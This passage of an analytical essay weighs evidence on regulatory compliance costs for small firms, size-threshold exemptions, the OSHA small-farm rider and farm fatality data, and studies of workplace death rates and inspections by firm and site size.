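Applying the model requires real figures for compliance costs, and the best-known estimates seem to contradict each other. In *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy*, Crain and Crain (2023) estimate that federal regulation costs manufacturers with fewer than 50 workers $50,100 per employee each year, compared with $24,800 for those with 100 or more. They wrote the study for the National Association of Manufacturers, a trade group. Crews (2026) still uses these figures in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, a yearly survey of regulation from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute.

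*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) finds instead that compliance work takes up the largest share of the wage bill in firms with about 500 employees. That share is about 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest.

Crain and Crain divide national cost totals for four kinds of regulation among industries and firm sizes. In manufacturing, environmental rules cost small firms $40,700 per employee and large firms $12,500. That difference is larger than the gap in total regulatory cost, because all the other rules together cost small manufacturers less than large ones, $9,400 per employee against $12,300. In services, where environmental rules cost almost nothing, the total is also lower for small firms.

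The environmental figures come from a single regression, in which a firm with 1 percent more employees spends 0.43 percent less per employee on pollution control. At that rate, a firm ten times as large would spend about 63 percent less per employee. But a paper that Crain and Crain do not cite, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian's *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (2013), found that manufacturers' cost of running pollution controls, per unit of economic activity, rose with the size of both the plant and the firm. It used the spending that plants reported in Census Bureau surveys, which cover most years from 1974 to 1994, plus 1999 and 2005.

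A simpler reason to doubt the $50,100 is that small manufacturers paid their workers only about $55,000 each in 2021, according to payroll data that Crain and Crain reproduce. Federal regulation would then cost these firms nearly as much as their entire workforce. As a check, Crain and Crain surveyed members of the association and got 283 responses. The survey produced almost the same total for manufacturing as a whole, about $350 billion, but split it very differently, with roughly $72,800 per employee in small firms, $10,200 in firms with 50 to 99 workers and $21,700 in larger ones. The figure for small firms exceeds their average pay and implies that a typical small manufacturer, with nine employees, spends about $669,000 a year on federal rules. The members who responded were probably much larger than this typical firm.

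The study's headline total of $3.1 trillion a year for the whole economy has a separate weakness, because about two thirds of it comes from comparing national incomes with an index of how well each country's laws suit business. The Economic Policy Institute's *NAM’s “Cost of Regulations” Estimate* criticized an earlier version of the study for using similar indices, which do not separate federal rules from state and local ones. A low American score might also only mean that American executives complain more.

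Trebbi and his co-authors built their estimate from individual jobs instead. They identified 829 tasks that involve complying with regulation among 19,636 task descriptions in a federal database of occupations. From these they estimated the share of each occupation's time spent on compliance, which is at least 34 percent for compliance officers. They combined these estimates with federal data on the jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined it.

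This method has the advantage of not relying on what managers say about regulation. Bradford warns that firms have a political reason to exaggerate their costs when asked, and that agencies have a reason to understate them. But the method misses some costs that probably fall most heavily on small firms. It doesn't count the time that owners of unincorporated businesses spend filling in forms, because they aren't on the payroll. It also leaves out fees to outside accountants and lawyers, and the one-time cost of learning the rules. The smallest firms' true share is therefore likely to be higher than the estimate, though it would have to be much higher to come close to Crain and Crain's gap.

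Trebbi and colleagues explain the low share in small firms mainly by exemptions and lighter rules, and found no evidence that softer enforcement plays a part. Above about 500 employees, firms can hire specialists who work more efficiently, and the share falls again. Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang (2024), in *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses*, call the result a "hump" that companies must climb as they grow.

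This finding doesn't refute Bradford's argument. A firm with ten workers may spend little on compliance because the expensive rules don't apply to it, and it might spend a great deal if they did. Most of the research Bradford reviews on particular rules finds higher costs per unit of size in small firms, sometimes even where those firms have partial exemptions. Trebbi and his co-authors do undermine the common claim that small firms now carry the heaviest burden. But a regulator deciding on an exemption needs to know what a particular rule would cost a small firm that had to follow it, and an average across all federal regulation doesn't show that cost.

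### Firms that stay below the line

In the original workshop example, with an exemption for firms with fewer than ten workers, hiring the tenth would cost the owner $5,000 a year on top of wages. Some owners would stop at nine, and if many did, firms would bunch just below the threshold.

The best-known case is France, where many labor rules start at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of their research, describes the rules as a "tax on firm size". The economists used the bunching at 49 to estimate the size of this tax. If a firm gives up profitable growth to stay at 49, its owner must expect the rules to cost more than the growth would earn. This method is more convincing than asking owners what the rules cost them, but it measures only the cost to firms and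 the lost output, not whether the rules help workers as intended.

Kaplow cites similar research from other countries. In Portugal, firms face many small jumps in cost, rather than one large one, and together these discourage growth. In the United States, some companies stayed small to avoid stricter financial reporting, and a separate study found that such companies' reports were worse than those of companies slightly above the threshold. Investors in the exempt companies therefore lost some of the protection the rules were meant to give them.

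Owners can also stay under a threshold without shrinking their business. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The “Small Business” Exemption Distortion* describes scrap dealers who split a growing business in two when it approached a sales limit, sometimes with one brother in charge of each half. The story is an anecdote from a group that campaigns against regulation, but it is plausible. The two halves handle as much scrap as before but pay for two sets of managers.

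Kaplow shows that bunching can be useful when a firm harms outsiders, although economists usually treat it as waste, and in France it may well be. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units a year and each does $1 of damage, for a total of $100. To become exempt, it cuts production to 40 units, each of which now does $2 of damage. The total falls to $80, so the neighbors are better off. If it cut production only to 60 units, the damage would rise to $120. If other exempt firms made up the lost production, the neighbors could be worse off even after the cut to 40.

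Exemptions might still be worth having if they help new firms get started. Researchers used a large language model to build a database of small business exemptions by industry in 48 states in 2023. They found that industries with more exemptions also have more new establishments and more new jobs, but other factors could explain this correlation. Some industries, such as restaurants, have many small new firms whatever the law does, and those firms may lobby for exemptions. States that favor business may pass exemptions and also have lower taxes. Because the database covers a single year, it can't show whether business formation rose after a state adopted an exemption, which would be better evidence.

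Even a proven effect on business formation would not show whether an exemption passes Bradford's test, because it reflects only part of the exemption's benefit and none of its harm. Some new firms could be small plants that pollute more than the large ones they replace, or one half of a scrap business that split in two to stay under a limit.

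## What do the death figures show about exempt farms?

Farming is among the most dangerous kinds of work in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths from work injuries in 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers (two half-time workers count as one). The sector that combines farming with forestry, fishing and hunting had 475 deaths, or 20.9 per 100,000, according to a table of the Bureau's figures by industry in Construction Dive, a trade news site. That is more than six times the national rate and more than twice the rate in construction.

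Loggers and fishers can't account for most of these deaths, even though their jobs are especially deadly. Only 77 fishing, hunting, forestry and logging workers died on the job across all industries in 2024. The sector's death rate also hasn't fallen along with the national rate. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, puts the sector's rate at 18.6 in 2022, when the national rate was 3.7.

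These figures can't show whether the small farm rider causes deaths. They combine exempt farms with large ones, and hazards such as bulls and grain bins exist whether or not inspectors are allowed to visit. It would help to know who dies on the exempt farms, and whether fewer people die in states that inspect them.

### Who dies on small farms

From 2011 through 2016, 1,807 people died on farms with 10 or fewer employees. Of these, 333 were employees, and the other 1,474 were farmers and members of their families. *When workers are killed on small farms, OSHA's hands are tied*, a 2018 investigation in The Counter by the nonprofit newsroom FairWarning, drew these figures from Bureau data.

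More than four in five of the dead were not employees, so the OSH Act would not have protected them on a farm of any size. If Congress dropped the rider, OSHA could investigate about 55 more deaths a year, but it would still have no authority over the other 245 or so.

Inspections might protect some farmers indirectly, since a guard on an auger protects the farmer as well as the employees. But only farms that hire someone would be inspected, and nobody knows how many of the 1,474 died on farms that hire no one.

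The figure of 333 is probably too low, because the Bureau often doesn't know how many people worked at the place where someone died. It is also hard to turn into a rate, because the headcount of about 1.2 million hired workers on exempt farms includes people who picked cherries for two weeks as whole workers. Dividing by that headcount gives fewer than 5 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, not far above the national rate, but the risk per hour worked must be a good deal higher.

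### How many states inspect small farms?

Sources disagree about how many states use their own money to inspect small farms. FairWarning counted three in 2018: California, Oregon and Washington. A later map shows twelve states and Puerto Rico. *Dairy Workers, State Protections, Worker's Compensation and the FMLA* (2025), by Farmworker Justice and the National Center for Farmworker Health, lists 22 states that go beyond federal law.

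These numbers measure different things. The 22 states include some that add sick leave or workers' compensation for farm workers, whether or not they inspect small farms. The map most likely counts states whose rules allow inspections of small farms in at least some circumstances, while FairWarning counted states that inspect them regularly.

Michigan's agency is allowed to inspect small farms under certain circumstances, but it did so only twice between July 2014 and August 2018, both times after a death. In roughly the same period, according to The Counter, California's inspectors looked into 68 accidents, 18 deaths and 107 complaints, and Oregon's handled 1,572 accidents and complaints. A small farm in Michigan was almost as unlikely to be inspected as one in a state under federal OSHA. Three is therefore the right number of states to count in a study of deaths, although some states may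 have changed their practice since 2018.

### What Somervell and Conway found

Two NIOSH researchers used this difference between states to look for an effect of the exemption. In *Does the Small Farm Exemption Cost Lives?*, Somervell and Conway (2011) compared annual farm fatality rates from 1993 to 2007 in three groups of states: California, Oregon and Washington; the 18 other states with their own programs for private employers; and the 29 states that rely on federal OSHA. They took death counts from the Bureau's census and worker counts from the government's household survey.

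In each of the 15 years, farm workers died at a higher rate in both groups of exempting states than in the three West Coast states. The rates were about 1.6 to 3 times as high, and the margins of error never overlapped. Neither exempting group had consistently higher rates than the other, so a state program does not seem to help farm workers if it exempts small farms.

The paper prints yearly rates for 2003 to 2007, for farming and for all other industries. Averaged over the five years, they come to:

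| States | Deaths per 100,000 workers in farming | Deaths per 100,000 in all other industries |
|---|---|---|
| California, Oregon and Washington | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| 18 other states with their own programs | 31.4 | 4.0 |
| 29 states under federal OSHA | 28.0 | 3.8 |

The small farm rider probably does not explain the whole gap, because work on the West Coast was also safer in shops, factories and building sites, which the rider does not cover (right-hand column). Farm death rates in the exempting states were at least twice as high as on the West Coast, but rates in other industries were also 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. If whatever makes West Coast work safer in general helps farms to the same degree, the gap specific to farming shrinks to a factor of about 1.5, though in single years that factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.0.

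Somervell and Conway also estimated that about 1,000 fewer people would have died in those five years if farms everywhere had matched the West Coast's death rate. They offered this as a rough sign of what is at stake, but the rider can't have caused all of those deaths. At the pace FairWarning reported, fewer than 300 employees die on small farms in five years. Even if the Bureau missed half of these deaths and inspectors could prevent all of them, they would save fewer than 600 people. The rest of the 1,000 would have to be farmers, their relatives and workers on large farms, whom the rider affects indirectly or not at all.

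FairWarning reported that the study "concluded" that deaths would decline without the exemption, but the paper itself calls for further investigation and states that "an adequate explanation cannot be determined from these data".

### What else is different on the West Coast?

West Coast farms grow a lot of fruit and vegetables that crews pick by hand, while Midwestern farms grow corn and soybeans with heavy machinery. FOX 9's *MN worksite safety* (2026) reports that corn farming had seven of the sector's 19 deaths in Minnesota in 2024, and dairy farming had three.

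In Somervell and Conway's breakdown by cause for 1993 to 2002, the three West Coast states had lower death rates from tractors, machinery and off-road vehicles, but not from highway crashes. The researchers point out that OSHA's farm rules cover machine guards and protective frames on tractors, so this is where inspections should make a difference. But the same pattern would appear if West Coast workers spent fewer hours near machines. The highway deaths help rule out the possibility that the household survey counted too many farm workers on the West Coast, since that would have made the highway death rate look too low there as well.

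Farm size is another difference. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization that investigated deaths on dairy farms, says that West Coast dairies tend to be larger than those in the Midwest and East, and that there are far fewer of them. Larger farms may be safer for reasons unrelated to inspection. In a 1999 Labor Department survey, workers on farms with 11 or more employees were far more likely than those on smaller farms to have goggles and respirators. But farms of that size are also the ones OSHA can inspect, so the survey doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of inspection.

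The mix of hired and self-employed people may matter most. People aged 55 and over accounted for 56 percent of the sector's deaths in 2022, according to NIOSH, and the average farm operator was 58. Hired workers are much younger. *A Cross-Sectional Legal Epidemiology Study of Associations Between State-Level Labor Laws (LLEI)*, by Santos, Ornelas and colleagues, reports an average age of 36.5 among Hispanic crop workers in a national survey from 2001 to 2017. Somervell and Conway's rates include unpaid relatives and semi-retired farmers. A state where hired crews do most of the work would therefore have a lower rate even if inspections prevented no deaths.

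States that adopt one protection for farm workers also tend to adopt others. California had a standard for preventing heat illness when federal OSHA had none (Congressional Research Service, 2017), and Washington had extra rules on tractor rollovers. Santos and colleagues scored states on whether their workers' compensation, minimum wage and overtime laws include farm workers. Workers in higher-scoring states were more likely to have drinking water, toilets and pesticide training. None of this measures deaths, but it suggests that a state willing to inspect small farms probably differs from its neighbors in other ways that keep workers safe.

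Oregon and Washington show how much these other factors can matter. Both inspect small farms, yet from 2003 to 2007 the farm fatality rate was 17.1 in Oregon and 9.7 in Washington.

There are still reasons to think inspection accounts for part of the gap. Somervell and Conway cite earlier research finding that OSHA enforcement reduced injuries in other industries. Matthew Keifer, a physician who has studied farm injuries in Wisconsin and now lives in Washington, told ProPublica that small farms under federal OSHA don't always make safety a priority because they know an investigation is unlikely. In Washington he sees "a healthy preoccupation about the possibility of being inspected".

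The rider probably causes deaths, but more likely tens a year than hundreds. If the leftover factor of 1.5 were entirely due to inspection, inspecting small farms everywhere would prevent about a third of the deaths among their hired workers, or 18 a year by FairWarning's count. Any benefit to farmers and their families would be additional. A better test would compare small farms with large ones within each state, since the rider should raise deaths only on the small ones. Somervell and Conway could not run this test because the Bureau did not publish deaths by farm size.

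### Children

Forty people under 18 died of injuries at work in 2024, up from 23 the year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fifteen of the 40 who died in 2024 were under 16. These figures cover all industries, and they are small enough to vary a lot from year to year. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2018 that more than half of the children who died at work between 2003 and 2016 died in agriculture, although few working children have farm jobs.

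The rider stops OSHA from investigating when a hired 15-year-old dies on a small farm, though it makes no difference when the child is the farmer's own. A 1999 Senate proposal to allow such investigations failed. Marsha Salzwedel, a specialist in youth farm safety, points out in The Counter that child labor laws still protect hired children on farms of every size. Those laws mainly govern which jobs a child may do and at what age, so they are less useful for finding out why a permitted job was fatal.

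More children work on their family's farm than for someone else. NIOSH estimates that in 2014 about 455,000 people under 20 lived on a farm and worked there, while 266,000 had hired farm jobs. About 4,000 were injured while working. The survey behind these estimates last ran in 2014, so the current risk to children is even less certain than the risk to adults.

### Deaths without an official cause

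In December 2009 a machine on a small Vermont dairy farm caught the clothing of José Obeth Santiz Cruz, a worker from Mexico, and strangled him. Vermont runs its own safety program but follows the federal exemption. The state sent two inspectors, decided that the farm had too few employees to be covered, and did not investigate.

ProPublica found 44 incidents on dairy farms since 2005 that OSHA offices said they could not investigate because of the exemption. They include deaths, injuries, complaints from workers and referrals from other officials, such as medical examiners. In Wisconsin, OSHA has investigated some deaths on small farms by treating the workers' housing as a temporary labor camp. In three other Wisconsin cases, it said it had no authority, although the workers also lived on the farm. In one of those cases, an undocumented Mexican immigrant had drowned in a manure lagoon. OSHA's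 decision to investigate a death on a small farm therefore depended partly on how an OSHA office classified the worker's housing.

Smoley, a columnist for the produce trade, quotes ProPublica's count of at least 17 worker deaths on Wisconsin dairy farms since 2009, 12 of them on farms with fewer than 11 workers.

A medical examiner can establish that a worker suffocated, but an OSHA investigator also asks whether he had training, whether a guard was missing and whether the owner had ignored earlier warnings. Three deaths on farms owned or partly owned by Ronald Wood, a Pennsylvania dairy farmer, show what can go undiscovered when nobody asks those questions. When a machine killed a worker in 2006, OSHA investigated because the farm had more than ten employees. The inspector found that a guard costing about $100 would have prevented the accident, and that Wood and his brother knew the rules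 required one.

By 2014 Wood had fewer than 11 employees. That July a tractor crushed his nephew to death, and in June 2015 Jason Kingsley, who was 26, died in a silo when he ran out of air. Wood did not report either death to OSHA, and OSHA could not penalize him for that. It did not investigate the deaths. Some facts about Kingsley's death came out only because his family sued. Wood testified that he had not trained his employees to work safely in silos or given them safety equipment. The case was settled on undisclosed terms, without any finding about the cause.

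Wood's farm remained unsafe even after an investigation. OSHA reduced its proposed penalties for the 2006 violations from $26,600 to $8,400, then found more unguarded machinery a year later and again in 2012. Still, anyone who read the 2006 report could learn which guard was missing, while there is no comparable record of the later deaths.

Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute. When Brandon Mullen died in an Iowa grain bin in 2013, his parents sued his employer, but a judge ruled that workers' compensation was their only remedy. His father had wanted to show that Mullen had been working alone and without a harness.

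### How the exemption erases data

OSHA instructs its staff to record "No Inspection" when they do not inspect an exempt farm, and to give the spending law as the reason. They may add a narrative only to explain why they did not inspect. OSHA also may not survey exempt farms.

Many deaths are not recorded even briefly. FairWarning searched OSHA documents and news reports, interviewed people, and found 63 uninvestigated deaths on small farms from 2013 to mid-2018. At 55 employee deaths a year, about 300 would have occurred in that period. In New York, the state health department counted 34 deaths on dairy farms from 2007 to 2012, and OSHA followed up on four of them.

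The Bureau's census counts more of these deaths because it doesn't depend on inspectors. Its staff reviewed more than 25,500 documents for 2024, from sources including coroners, police and state agencies. They can therefore count a death that OSHA never investigated, although if nobody assessed safety in that case, the census has no finding to report.

Nonfatal injuries are easier to miss than deaths. Employers with 10 or fewer employees don't have to keep injury records, as the Economic Policy Institute notes, and the Bureau's yearly injury survey leaves out farms of that size. NIOSH's figure of 21,020 farm injuries that required time off work in 2021 and 2022 therefore covers only larger farms, and NIOSH warns of underreporting even there.

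OSHA also has incomplete information about who is exempt. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general flagged missing injury data from employers and nearly 500 OSHA inspections, not necessarily of farms, that spending limits may have barred, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

The missing data make the exemption harder to challenge. Critics have to show that inspections would make small farms safer, but the rider prevents OSHA from collecting much of the evidence that would settle the question.

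### The case for leaving small farms alone

The American Farm Bureau Federation did not respond to FairWarning's requests for comment, but farmers' allies in Congress have raised concerns about OSHA inspections. In 2013, when OSHA was preparing a program of random inspections on New York dairy farms, seven of the state's representatives worried that it would treat immigrants' housing as labor camps. They wrote that a dairy farmer hires people "with the understanding and intent that the employee will be here long term", and they objected to the assumption that workers who are foreign or speak little English must be temporary.

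This is a good legal argument, because cows need milking all year and OSHA's definition of a labor camp requires seasonal or temporary employees. The agency conceded the point and limited the program to farms with 11 or more employees. But an estimated 80 percent of New York's dairy workers live and work on small farms, so the program missed most of the people it was meant to protect. The letter contains a legal reason for not covering these workers but no evidence that they were safe.

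Cost is a more practical objection. The Wood brothers told OSHA how hard it was to stay in business, and many small farmers could truthfully say the same. Learning the rules takes about as much work on a small farm as on a large one, but the equipment is often cheap. The missing guard cost about $100, and Mullen's father put the price of a harness and rope at a couple of hundred dollars.

Salzwedel argues that voluntary measures work better than regulation, and her organization publishes guidelines for matching farm jobs to a child's age. The research that Somervell and Conway summarize offers little support for her claim. A review of 8,616 studies on preventing farm injuries found only eight that met its standards, and these did not show that education works. They gave some support to financial incentives and laws requiring protective frames on new tractors. In other industries, OSHA's enforcement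 seems to have reduced injuries, while its advisory visits did not.

The death figures support a stronger argument for the farmers' side. Most people who die on small farms are farmers and their relatives, and no inspector can order a 70-year-old who works alone to repair his own tractor. Money for safer equipment might therefore save more lives than inspections. But this is a reason to offer farmers help as well as enforcement, and the rider also bars OSHA from giving help. Mary Bauer, who advises employers on safety for OSHA in Wisconsin, told FairWarning that the people who could point out hazards "can't get to the farm".

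## Are small businesses more dangerous than large ones?

Small size and high death rates go together in factories as well as on farms. Between 1992 and 2001, American factories with fewer than 20 workers had 8.1 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, compared with 1.1 in factories with 1,000 or more. But a small factory may belong to a large company, and lawmakers who exempt small employers usually have independent businesses in mind, such as a stand-alone machine shop.

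RAND, a nonprofit research organization, tried to separate the effects of site size and firm size in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006). John Mendeloff and three co-authors used the records of 17,481 deaths that federal and state OSHA inspectors investigated in those ten years. Inspectors had recorded the number of employees at the site and in the whole firm. The researchers calculated death rates for each combination of site size and firm size, using Census Bureau employment figures. They studied deaths because they suspected that small employers often fail to report lesser injuries. Their figures omit most highway crashes and assaults, which OSHA rarely investigates.

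There are three reasons to expect small firms to be more dangerous than large ones. Insurers base a large company's workers' compensation premiums on its own claims but charge a small firm roughly the average for its industry, so a small firm saves little by preventing injuries. OSHA also fines small firms less. Finally, few small workplaces have a safety specialist. In a survey from the early 1980s, 2 percent of sites with 8 to 99 workers employed one, compared with 59 percent of sites with 500 or more.

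### Small sites and small firms

The results were unexpected. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 manufacturing workers for selected business sizes, from the 2006 summary by Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?* The figures exclude logging, which the government then classed as manufacturing and which has very small crews and a very high death rate.

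| Workers in the whole firm | Sites with 1–19 workers | Sites with 20–49 | Sites with 100–249 | Sites with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.4 | – | – | – |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 | – | – |
| 100–249 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 2.4 | – |
| 500–999 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 | – |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The answer depends on whether the comparison is by site size or firm size. Among firms with 1,000 or more workers (bottom row), the death rate was 8.2 at the smallest sites and 1.1 at the largest, which suggests that small workplaces are more dangerous. Among sites with fewer than 20 workers (first column), the rate was 3.4 if the site was the whole firm and 21.7 if it belonged to a firm with 20 to 49 workers, which suggests that small businesses are safer. But these independent businesses look safe only in comparison with other small sites, since their death rate was still three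 times that of the largest sites.

Transportation and services had the same pattern. In transportation and utilities, the rate at sites with fewer than 20 workers was 5.1 in the smallest firms, 17.7 in firms with 20 to 49 workers and 6.8 in the largest firms.

Some of the difference between small and large sites comes from the work they do. A steel mill with 50 workers probably does different work from one with 1,000. But when RAND compared sites within nine narrowly defined manufacturing industries, the smallest sites had the highest death rate in eight of them, typically about five times the lowest. Shipyards with fewer than 20 workers had a death rate of 119, compared with 8 in those with 1,000 or more.

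### Is it the owner?

The only explanation RAND's researchers could think of for the good record of independent shops is that the owner is often there. An owner who works beside the employees may feel more responsible for their safety than a hired manager would. This would also explain why the advantage disappears at larger sites, where even an owner who is present can't watch the whole shop floor. The researchers call the idea speculative. They had no earlier evidence that owners make workplaces safer, and their data don't record whether an owner was on site.

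Some deaths may also be counted in the wrong size category. Inspectors usually record whatever headcount a company official gives them, and nobody checks it. Suppose a worker dies on the night shift at a firm whose only site is a factory with 30 employees. If the inspector records the 12 people on that shift as the size of the site, the death is counted under small sites of mid-sized firms.

A few such mistakes would greatly change the rate for those sites because few people work there. With logging included, the rate for small sites of firms with 20 to 49 workers was 33.1, based on 80 deaths, which implies a workforce of about 24,000. About 1.3 million people worked at factories with 20 to 49 workers that were their firm's only site. If 50 of the 80 deaths belonged to that larger group, the small sites' rate would fall from 33.1 to about 12, while the larger group's rate would rise only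 from 2.3 to 2.7.

In construction, a similar problem produced an impossible figure of 1,507 deaths per 100,000 workers at small sites of firms with 20 to 49 employees. OSHA counts the people on a building site, but the Census Bureau counts everyone who works out of the contractor's office. RAND was dividing the deaths of crews from larger offices by the number of people in small offices, so it left construction out of its main comparisons. Some factories also send out repair or installation crews, so the manufacturing figures may contain a milder form of the same error.

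RAND also ran an analysis that took all its headcounts from OSHA's files. For 1984 to 1995, it compared factories where someone had died with factories in the same high-injury industries that OSHA had chosen more or less at random for inspection. Among sites with fewer than 20 workers, those that were the entire firm again had the lowest risk. Sites of that size belonging to firms with 20 to 49 workers had 2.4 times that risk, compared with more than six times in the table. So independent shops probably are safer, but by less than the table suggests.

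Small firms in general also looked worse in this analysis. Among single-site firms, those with fewer than 20 workers had twice the risk of those with 20 to 49, and more than five times the risk of those with 500 to 999.

### Deaths and broken rules

After most factory deaths, inspectors cited a serious violation, meaning one that OSHA considers a substantial threat to life or health. In states under federal OSHA, they cited one after 72 percent of deaths at sites with fewer than 20 workers and 54 percent at sites with 1,000 or more. In states with their own programs, the figures were 60 percent at the small sites and 67 percent at the large ones.

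The share of deaths that involve a violation doesn't differ much by size, but small sites have many more deaths per worker. Small factories, excluding logging, have an overall death rate of 4.9. If 70 percent of deaths involve a violation at sites of every size, the rate of deaths with violations is 3.4 at small factories and 0.8 at the largest.

Mendeloff and colleagues conclude in their summary that greater noncompliance can explain "most of the difference" in death rates, but in the full study they attribute only some of it to noncompliance. The second conclusion is safer, because a violation that an inspector finds after a death may have had little to do with the death. The study also doesn't compare these factories with similar ones where nobody died. If seven in ten small factories have a serious violation on an ordinary day, finding one after seven in ten deaths would be little evidence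 that violations cause deaths. The citations are still evidence against the idea that deaths in small businesses are mostly freak accidents at workplaces that follow the rules.

### Construction since 2003

*Fatal Injuries among Small Construction Establishments* (2018), by Dong, Wang and colleagues at CPWR, a construction safety research center, provides the construction figures that RAND could not produce. It uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of deaths. From 2008 to 2016, the death rate at establishments with fewer than 20 workers rose 57 percent, from 15.5 to 24.4 per 100,000, while the rate at larger ones fell about 30 percent. In 2016, the small establishments had 37 percent of the industry's employees and 67 percent of its deaths.

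The choice of years makes the rise look steeper, because the comparison starts just after a sharp fall and ends just after a sharp rise. Deaths at establishments with ten or fewer workers fell from 359 in 2007 to 262 in 2008, as the recession began, and rose from 290 in 2015 to 378 in 2016. About a fifth of deaths had no record of the employer's size, and the researchers assumed that these were spread across sizes in the same way as the rest. But the small establishments had a significantly higher death rate throughout 2003 to 2016, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of years.

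Falls account for much of the problem. Establishments with ten or fewer workers had about 62 percent of the industry's fatal falls from 2011 to 2016, and more than a third of those falls were from 15 feet or less.

### Do inspections help?

The best evidence on the effects of safety inspections comes from inspections assigned at random. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The study found no harm to employment, payroll or sales, although the margin of error for sales included a fall of about 8 percent.

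The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because employers' own logs can be misleading. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better records, so logged injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries do not.

In testimony to a House subcommittee, Levine (2012) compared the study to a clinical trial, but the Department of Labor reviewed it and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its sample, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. They also studied only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and the average firm had 34, so almost none would have been small enough for OSHA's spending-law exemptions.

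A later study used OSHA's lottery for inspecting workplaces with high injury rates. It covered 13,251 sites from 2001 to 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. An inspection reduced injuries that led to days away from work by about 4 percent, or 0.8 per site over four years. If inspections had no effect, a result this large would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100. A 4 percent reduction of that size would mean a typical site had about 20 such injuries in four years, so these were not small workshops.

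The evidence on very small firms is mixed. RAND cites research on the years 1992 to 1998 that found inspections reduced injuries by a larger percentage at sites with fewer than 100 workers, and not at all at sites with more than 250. Only inspections that ended in a penalty reduced injuries. The others had no effect or even did harm, perhaps because managers took a clean inspection as a sign that nothing needed attention.

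*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, but the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one program. The review also describes an American study in which repeat violations became more common after inspections in firms with up to 20 employees and less common in firms with 250 or more. The increase at small firms is consistent with the research on injuries, because a small firm could fix its worst hazard and still break other rules. But the increase suggests that one visit may not be enough for a firm that has nobody in charge of safety.

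Survey evidence suggests that inspections at least lead small employers to pay more attention to safety. *Safety activities in small businesses* (Sinclair and Cunningham, 2014) analyzed a 2002 telephone survey that asked 722 firms with fewer than 250 employees about six safety activities, such as training new employees and checking the workplace for hazards. Firms that OSHA had inspected in the past five years reported an average of 3.4 activities, and the others reported 2.2. The difference remained after adjusting for firm size and the industry's injury rate. But OSHA often inspects after an accident, and the accident itself could have prompted the extra activities. Owners were also reporting their own conduct and may have overstated it.

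ISHN's *What's up with small business safety* reports that only about a quarter of small firms had been inspected. RAND explains why OSHA might reasonably continue to inspect so few. If workers at a site with 10 people face five times the risk of workers at a site with 150, an inspection that cuts risk by the same percentage at both will still prevent three times as much harm at the larger one. Travel time also makes small sites more expensive to inspect per worker. RAND also found that death rates at sites with fewer than 11 workers, which OSHA exempted from its planned inspections, had fallen at least as fast since 1984 as rates at larger sites.

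This argument is about where to send a limited number of inspectors, and it doesn't justify barring them from small sites when a worker complains or dies. RAND also notes that requests for OSHA's free safety consultations have risen sharply only when employers believed an inspection had become much more likely, so even rare inspections may lead more employers to ask for advice.

### Injuries that nobody writes down

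An employer that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous calendar year doesn't have to keep OSHA's injury log, unless OSHA or the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks for it in writing. The limit applies to the whole company, not to each site. Exempt employers must still report deaths within eight hours and the most serious injuries within 24.

Many larger employers keep poor records too. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, a study of reporting in Michigan, cites research in which 90 percent of employers in Washington State failed to record injuries correctly. In a survey of four states, fewer than half of employers required to keep a log did so.

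Small sites look much safer in statistics on minor injuries than in statistics on deaths. At the time of RAND's study, the smallest sites had the lowest reported rate of lost-workday injuries in every sector except construction and mining. In California from 1992 to 2001, factories with fewer than 20 workers employed 11 percent of manufacturing workers but reported 18 percent of the hospitalizations and 32 percent of the deaths.

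Underreporting of injuries is a more likely explanation for small factories' records than a more lethal mix of accidents, because a sprained back is much easier to leave out than a death. RAND checked the mix of accidents and found that electrocutions, which are rare but often fatal, were somewhat more common at small sites. In a group with a death rate of 4, however, the extra electrocutions would account for only about 0.1.

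However, excluding highway crashes and assaults, OSHA's files contain about 1,100 fewer manufacturing deaths for the decade than the Bureau's census. If all the missing deaths had happened in independent shops with fewer than 20 workers, the death rate in those shops would have been about 16 with logging included, roughly half the rate of 33.1 at small sites of firms with 20 to 49 workers. Unreported deaths alone therefore can't explain the whole difference, but unreported deaths and wrong headcounts together could.

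Missing records also affect which workplaces OSHA inspects. Its lottery program selects workplaces with high reported injury rates, and an employer that keeps no log has no rate to report. The agency's list of low-hazard industries also depends on reported injuries, so an industry full of small employers may qualify partly because those employers report so little.

### What a firm's headcount can tell a regulator

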